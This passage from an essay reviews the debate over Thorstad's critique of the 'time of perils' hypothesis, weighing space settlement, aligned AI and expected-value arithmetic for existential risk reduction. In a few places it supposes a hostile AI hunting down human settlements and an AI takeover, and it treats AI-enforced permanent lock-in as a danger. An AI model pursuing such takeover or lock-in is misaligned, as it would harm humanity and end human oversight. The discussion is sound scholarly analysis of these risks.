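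Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, disputes that these risks are so closely shared. A hostile AI or a dangerous ideology can travel as information, but someone has to receive it. Some groups would leave Earth to get away from everyone else, and they might cut off communication, perhaps with a superintelligent AI of their own to guard them. Attacking them physically would be slow and usually pointless. Only a minority of settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

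One forum reader answered that an AI set on killing people would not need a receiver, since sending an automated probe is much easier than sending a colony. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits. The reader replied that the same is true of isolated islanders on Earth, so distance adds little protection. Within the solar system, the reader's argument seems better. Another reader noted that a settlement on a hostile planet can't survive without advanced technology, which counts against Rendall's suggestion that some settlements might last a long time in Neolithic conditions.

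Space settlement seems more likely to help against engineered pandemics. A reader of Thorstad's forum post pointed out that people on Mars would have time to react after seeing everyone on Earth fall ill, and would already live in airlocked, closely monitored habitats. Thorstad agreed that settlements would help against many catastrophes. But he thought a pandemic that killed visibly over weeks would probably leave survivors on Earth too, so the pessimist must have in mind something like a virus that infects everyone silently before it activates, and that could also reach Mars. The reader replied that more settlements would mean more time to detect it. Another reader thought many engineered pandemics would start with laboratory accidents, so nobody would be trying to spread them to other planets.

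They also disagreed about how fast people could settle space. The reader who had raised airlocks imagined the number of colonies doubling every century, which would give about a thousand after ten centuries and a million after twenty. Thorstad thought this too fast, given that the nearest star system is more than four light years away. But colonists could settle moons and asteroids, or build habitats in space, without leaving the solar system. So settlement might protect people from pandemics within a few centuries. The distances between stars could also hold back a hostile AI, but spreading people across them would take far longer. Settlement by itself therefore does little to reduce the risk from AI, the largest on Ord's list.

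### Advanced AI

That item is also the basis of the remaining argument. A reader of the forum version observed that an AI capable of wiping out humans on several planets could also protect them from almost everything else, if it were aligned with human aims. Anyone who fears AI because of its power has therefore accepted much of the case that it would end the danger. Thorstad agreed in the same discussion that if the other arguments fail, it becomes more important to get this one right.

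The argument needs several premises:

1. People build AI far more capable than themselves within the next few centuries.
2. The systems that come to hold most of the power are aligned.
3. Those systems can detect and stop every serious threat, including engineered pathogens and hostile AI.
4. Governments and the public let them do so, or cannot prevent it.
5. The protection lasts, through changes in politics and technology and across any settlements in space, for as long as the future is supposed to last.

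Protection must last, which is easy to overlook. Preventing a catastrophe this century is a much smaller achievement than preventing all of them. Another reader doubted that an AI that merely refrains from killing everyone would keep good values for millions of years, or cooperate with AIs in distant colonies that might have developed different ones.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, argued in the same discussion that extinction risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Several of his reasons don't depend on AI. Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation will protect them from disease. Countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to survive the nuclear winter. Local production will let industry regrow after a disruption, and space settlements will survive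 local disasters. He also argued that aligned AI can block misaligned AI, and that advanced technology can keep policies stable, with AI police enforcing the same treaties for billions of years.

Shulman added that the world is likely to move from one situation to another until it reaches a stable one. For example, suppose that in every century humanity has a 20% chance of dying out and a 5% chance of reaching a permanently safe condition. Since both outcomes are permanent, the chance that humanity ends up safe is 5/25, or 20%, even though risk never gradually declines. That chance depends on whether such a condition exists and how easily humanity can reach it. If the chance of reaching it is only 0.01% per century and the extinction risk is still 20%, humanity has about a 0.05% chance of ending up safe.

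Thorstad doubted that anything short of superintelligence could make safety permanent. He told another reader that risk might fall for a while and then rise again, since there will be more destructive technologies and more irresponsible leaders. Most items on Shulman's list are open to this objection. Better disease control, for example, lowers the risk from known kinds of attack but does not guarantee safety from weapons nobody has thought of. Stable enforcement would guarantee it, which is why the argument depends so heavily on AI.

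The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that Thorstad had refuted a few particular arguments and then written as if only AI could end the danger. Cotton-Barratt thought it likely that people could organise themselves and share information in new ways, and so build institutions robust enough to correct their own errors. He conceded that such methods are a long way off and might end up being called a kind of AI. He also conceded that he had not worked the argument out, because he thought the argument from AI was by far the strongest. Other readers suggested that the supply of dangerous discoveries may be limited, in which case new threats would eventually stop appearing. Cotton-Barratt is right about the logic, because Thorstad's survey supports only the weaker claim that the arguments people had spelled out without relying on AI were not enough.

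In a separate paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues against the view that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, because he thinks it rests on implausible assumptions about growth. But the argument for lasting safety does not require a sudden leap, since progress over a century or two could still produce a protective AI in time. If Thorstad is right about the singularity, the pessimist has somewhat less reason to hope for protection from AI, but also one less reason to fear AI in the near future.

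More recent work treats permanence itself as a danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) considers AI that compresses a century of progress into a decade. That would help shorten the perilous period, since the dangerous inventions would arrive within years instead of centuries. But the paper counts mechanisms that could lock in values among the "grand challenges" of such a period, alongside AI takeover, highly destructive technologies and the concentration of power. An AI police force that could enforce a good treaty for a billion years could also keep a tyranny in power for as long. Thorstad's models leave this outcome out, although a permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe. The pessimist's case therefore depends on AI making the world both stable and worth preserving, and on people getting this right before anything becomes permanent.

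## Is a small chance of lasting safety enough to restore the astronomical value?

Even if Thorstad is right that nobody has given a good argument for the time of perils hypothesis, it could still be true, and an unlikely scenario can supply most of an action's expected value if it is valuable enough. Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, unless some comparable scenario reverses them. To show that the stakes are low, a critic must show that the scenarios most favourable to longtermism are vanishingly improbable. Thorstad's working paper made the weaker claim that the hypothesis is "probably false".

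### What a 1% chance is worth

Thorstad's formula can put numbers on this reply, although the calculation here is a new illustration and does not come from his papers. Suppose someone gives 1% credence to a perilous period of two centuries followed by a post-peril risk of 0.01%, and 99% credence to a constant risk of 20% per century. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160v if the danger passes and 0.1v if it doesn't, so its expected value is

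0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v ≈ 1.7v.

That is 17 times the figure for constant risk, but still less than the value of two centuries of human life. If the post-peril risk is one in 100 million, the same credence gives about 16,000v. The table repeats the calculation for other credences.

| Post-peril risk per century | 50% credence | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 80v | 1.7v | 0.12v | 0.10v |
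| 1 in a million | 8,000v | 160v | 1.7v | 0.12v |
| 1 in 100 million | 800,000v | 16,000v | 160v | 1.7v |

A hundredfold fall in credence lowers the value of the cut in risk about as much as a hundredfold rise in post-peril risk. Some credence in the hypothesis is therefore not enough unless it is large compared with the later risk. If that risk is one in 100 million per century, humanity can expect to last about ten billion years. Growth in the value of each century makes the cut worth much more, though. If each safe century is worth a billion v, as in Xu's scenario of rapid expansion, even a one-in-a-million credence in the top row's scenario makes the cut worth about 160,000v.

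### Uncertainty about the level of risk

Carl Shulman supported the reply with a result from climate economics. He was commenting on *The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 forum essay that argued that new threats will permanently keep the risk of catastrophe above zero, and estimated humanity's expected future at about 8,200 years. The economist Martin Weitzman had shown that if we are unsure which discount rate is right, we should discount the very distant future at close to the lowest rate we find plausible.

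Suppose the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 100 centuries is practically zero at the higher risk and about 82% at the lower one, which averages to 41%. The possibility of high risk halves the chance of a long future but doesn't make it negligible. Shulman thought humanity was more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state. He put the risk after that at about one in a million per century, excluding exotic possibilities such as the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. If the perilous period lasts two centuries, these estimates would make a 10% cut in risk worth about 8,000v.

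Christian Gollier challenged Weitzman's result in 2004, pointing out that averaging future values instead of present ones gives the opposite answer, with the discount rate rising towards the highest plausible rate. Most economists in the later debate think something like Weitzman's conclusion is right. The dispute matters little here because humanity's overall chance of surviving is the average of its chances under each hypothesis.

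A more serious problem is that a long expected future does not by itself make a cut in risk valuable. In the example with risks of 20% and 0.2%, the future is worth 4v or 499v, for an average of about 250v. But a 10% cut is worth 0.1v at either level of risk, as in the Simple Model, so its expected value is also 0.1v.

An easy mistake here is to average risk and value separately before multiplying them. The average risk is 10.1% and the average value of surviving this century is 252.5v, so a 10% cut in risk would seem to be worth about 2.6v, which is over 25 times too much. This calculation wrongly combines the risk reduction available in permanently vulnerable worlds with the enormous future of permanently safe ones. Linch Zhang, a reader of Thorstad's forum post, credited a friend with a similar warning.

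*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, is open to this objection. It takes an estimate of 0.1% a year, associated with the economist Nicholas Stern, and averages it with Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. The resulting discount rate is close to Ng's. If risk is constant, a lower estimate raises the value of removing a fixed number of percentage points of risk, but never above v. Shulman's own version avoids this objection because he expects a world that is dangerous now to become safe later.

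### Survival as evidence

If humanity lasts for thousands of centuries, that will be evidence that the risk was low. This point came up when a forum user, tobycrisford, argued against Chappell that anyone who gives 10% credence to an enormous future must also think extinction in some distant century extremely unlikely, which looks just as overconfident as dismissing the time of perils. If risk were 0.1% in the 50th century and halved every century after that, it would be about 10^-18 by the 100th.

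But tobycrisford soon withdrew the objection. Risk in the Nth century only has to fall in proportion to 1/N for the expected length of the future to be infinite, and that is a modest assumption about a civilisation that has already survived N centuries.

An infinite expected value can accumulate very slowly. If the risk in the Nth century is 1/(N + 4), it starts at 20% and falls to 16.7%, then 14.3%, and so on. If every century has the same value v, the first billion years are worth only about 58v in expectation. Reducing this century's risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%, adds about 1.5v over that period. If the value of each century instead grew linearly from v, the same reduction would add about a million v.

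The reason the estimate of risk falls also matters. Suppose someone is sure that risk is constant but doesn't know its level, and spreads their credence over the possible levels in proportion to (1 − r)³. Their estimate for this century is 20%, and their estimate for the Nth century, if humanity survives until then, is again exactly 1/(N + 4). They therefore give humanity the same chance of surviving any given number of centuries as someone who thinks the risk itself is falling this way. Yet for them, the cut is worth only 0.1v, because most of the catastrophes it prevents would happen in high-risk worlds, where another would soon follow. Evidence that risk was low all along therefore doesn't help the pessimist, who needs the risk itself to fall.

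### Thorstad's concession and his four answers

In the discussion of his forum post, Thorstad agreed that a one-in-a-million chance that a strong time of perils hypothesis is true, with a very short perilous period and very low later risk, is enough on many assumptions to give reducing existential risk astronomical value. He then gave four reasons why this doesn't settle the question.

He calls one of them "shedding zeroes". If someone thinks the best longtermist project is 10^15 times better than the best alternative, a credence of 10^-5 in the time of perils cuts that advantage to 10^10. Doubts about expected value maximisation and about whether the future will be good may each remove another zero. Thorstad suggested that doubt about the time of perils alone might remove three to ten. An advantage of 10^15 would still be large after losing ten zeroes, but many of the values in the table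 are too small to lose even three.

Thorstad also answered that risk might fall and then rise again, which would reduce the value of the future far more than one might expect. Suppose risk falls to one in 100 million after two centuries, but one century in every hundred is as dangerous as ours. The future after the perilous period is then worth about 500v instead of 100 million v, and a 10% cut in risk today is worth about 8v instead of 1.6 million v. If we give this scenario a 1% chance, it adds less than a tenth of one century's value to the expected value of the cut.

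Thorstad also argues that longtermists still need a positive argument for the time of perils hypothesis. Without one, he thinks its probability would be very low, perhaps below one in a billion, because few quantities in nature stay moderate for a long time, rise sharply, then drop to almost nothing and remain there forever. In a later discussion, he added that assigning a probability to a model is not an argument for it.

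Owen Cotton-Barratt, in another forum discussion, questioned whether risk per century is the right way to think about the danger. He compared humanity to a crew who might fall overboard while putting up a sail. They don't know when they will try, but they only have to do it once. Suppose the attempt carries a 50% risk and everything before and after it is safe. Because the danger comes only once, making the attempt a tenth less dangerous adds five percentage points to the chance of a safe future, however long the crew waits. In Thorstad's model, a long perilous period makes such a reduction nearly worthless.

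The blogger titotal replied that nuclear weapons have been a standing risk since their invention, and that later technologies may be too, perhaps leaving a permanent risk of around 1%. Cotton-Barratt agreed about nuclear weapons but thought most of the risk from AI was not a standing risk. He also agreed that a permanent 1% risk would rule out a very large future. He thought the question was whether humanity has any real chance of finding a safer arrangement, not whether it probably will.

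### Is permanently high risk any less surprising?

Zhang objected to Thorstad's low prior on the grounds that every alternative is surprising too. Someone who accepts that risk is high this century has three main options:

1. Risk has always been high and will stay high.
2. Risk used to be low, has risen, and will stay high.
3. Risk used to be low, has risen, and will fall again.

Existential risk has almost certainly not always been high. At 20% per century, the chance that *Homo sapiens* would have survived its 3,000 or so centuries is about one in 10^291. If risk is high today, then, it has almost certainly risen. Zhang saw no strong reason to think the rise is permanent rather than temporary, and would not give a temporary rise a probability below 10% without positive arguments for a permanent one. Zhang added that most of the surprise comes from the claim that risk is high today, which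 the pessimist has already accepted.

Another reader answered that risk could also swing up and down, drift at random or follow a trend, and that many such paths lead to more danger later. If risk swings, a long safe past may only mean that the swings are slow. The hypothesis Thorstad targets is also narrower than Zhang's third option, since it requires a short perilous period and very low risk afterwards. Zhang conceded having overlooked oscillation, and allowed that priors alone might justify being 90% to 99.9% confident that the hypothesis is false, but not much more. The other reader didn't defend a tiny credence in it either, reasoning that technology probably has an upper limit and that even randomly drifting risk should therefore settle down eventually.

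Zhang also looked at dangers that individuals face. Someone who is shot at and missed is soon about as safe as before, and many infections raise the risk of death only temporarily. Hardly anyone repeatedly faces a one-in-four chance of death. The other reader suspected that this is partly because people who do face such odds don't survive long.

But Zhang noticed that personal risks almost never fall to even a tenth of their old level. This weakens the case more than the point about oscillation does. If total risk merely returns to Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 for natural dangers after two centuries, even 10% credence in that drop makes a 10% cut worth only about 16v. For the cut to be worth thousands of v without growth in value, the world has to become far safer than it was before people invented dangerous technology, and Zhang's examples offer no precedent for that.

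### Bentham's Bulldog and the largest futures

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog made the reply with much larger numbers. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a response to Thorstad's *Three mistakes* paper, supposes that there is only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and that humanity, after avoiding one catastrophe, has only a 10% chance of reaching that state before another strikes. In Thorstad's model, the second figure is roughly the chance of surviving ten more centuries at 20% risk per century. Together, these doubts divide the value of preventing the catastrophe by 100.

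Bentham's Bulldog weighs this against Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10^52 happy people. Even 0.01% credence in that figure gives 10^48 expected lives. Cutting extinction risk by one part in 10^20 then saves 10^28 expected lives, or 10^26 after dividing by 100. A civilisation that lasted only 10,000 years might also create immense value, for example through happy digital minds. There is also some chance that the future will hold far more than 10^52 people, or even infinitely many.

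One reader pointed out that the infinite version of the argument would give infinite expected value to every action, not only those that reduce risk, because some small chance of infinite value remains whatever anyone does. Another reader thought the argument for reducing risk had changed. It began with the claim that dangerous technology threatens a large future, but now it depends on a technology that can eliminate every other danger. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming will find that much harder to believe.

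In an exchange with Chappell, Vasco Grilo argued that an enormous future can be plausible even if no one can make it more likely. An action that only delays extinction by one second gives ten billion people a total of 317 extra years of life, however large the future could have been. Grilo also thinks people choose how much weight to give models without considering how extreme the models are. Suppose someone who knows no physics is asked whether gravity falls with the second, 20th or 200th power of distance. Giving each wrong answer a weight of only 3.3% would produce an average power of about 9.2, far from the correct value of 2.

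Chappell replied that an action might only postpone extinction but might also secure a very long future, and he finds the more favourable scenario credible. Grilo is right that placing small weights on extreme models needs justification. But his illustration assumes that an action's effect on the probability of a future shrinks exponentially as the value of that future grows, and he gave no evidence for such a steep decline.

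### The "nontrivial probability gambit"

Thorstad answered both Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He accuses them of a "nontrivial probability gambit", in which they assign a doubtful claim a small probability and observe that this is enough for their argument, instead of defending the claim with new evidence. He compares this to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because there is some chance of an infinite reward, but one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad also proposes the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols forever. The sensible response is to call this absurdly unlikely, and he would happily put its probability below 10^-100.

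Thorstad also argues that the time of perils hypothesis combines several strong claims about how high risk is now, how soon and how far it will fall, and how long it will stay low, perhaps for a million or a billion years without exception. He doesn't find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-15.

David Mathers, replying on the forum, thought the comparison with carols was poor because the time of carols is far more specific and nobody has ever argued for it. Above all, he said, people want to survive, and probably always will, so they have a lasting reason to push risk down. This seems right, and it explains why a permanent fall in risk deserves much more credence than an arbitrary story about the future, though not how much more. Mathers suspected that Thorstad was wrong to want an extremely low probability, and said he would probably side with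 Chappell if "extremely low" meant less than one in 10,000.

Chappell, the main respondent, complained that Thorstad had misread his post. He said it warned against what he now calls the "best model fallacy", which is calculating expected value from the likeliest model alone, and did not try to show that the hypothesis has a 1% chance. He also rejected Thorstad's view of who has to provide the argument, because reasonable people start from different priors and he thinks neither side can treat its own as the default. Chappell finds Shulman's case for lasting stability reasonably plausible, but finds some of Thorstad's confident assumptions implausible, such as those about how slowly people will settle space.

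Thorstad replied that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters. He said he had called the arguments "inconclusive" so that readers could judge how badly they fail, and that he does not state his own credence because his papers don't give adequate grounds for one. Mathers pointed out that Thorstad could have withheld his credence and still told readers that the longtermist argument fails only if the probability is extremely low. Chappell has the stronger case about the text, because the working paper moves from "probably false" to a conclusion about the importance of reducing risk, which does not follow. But Thorstad did understand the point about small probabilities, since he had acknowledged it on the forum three years earlier.

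His stronger complaint is that longtermists make the same move repeatedly, for the time of perils, for huge populations, and for the moral theories on which they should act on tiny probabilities. Some writers would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold. Condorcet suggested around 10^-5, Borel 10^-6, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10^-16. Greaves and MacAskill defend longtermism by arguing that the probabilities may not be so extreme. They suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, and note that it isn't fanatical to wear a seat belt against a one-in-a-million risk of death.

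Thorstad answers that the overall chance of success may be much lower once the other doubtful claims are counted. For example, a 1% chance of lasting safety reduces Greaves and MacAskill's figure to one in ten million. That is below Borel's threshold, so the longtermist's argument already fails under his rule. It is still about 200 million times higher than Monton's threshold, so under that rule the argument could survive several more doubts.

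A forum user called TFD further objected to Chappell's reasoning that one large positive term does not settle an expected value, because the other possibilities may include enough bad outcomes to cancel it. Chappell accepted this, and said he was offering a heuristic for people who cannot model every possible future. But unlike the other doubts, bad outcomes can make the expected value of preventing extinction negative. If a lasting good future has a 1% chance and an equally large bad one has a 0.9% chance, the net value falls by a factor of ten, much as Thorstad's image of shedding zeroes suggests. If the bad future has a 1.1% chance, preventing extinction does harm in expectation, and the harm grows with the size of the future.
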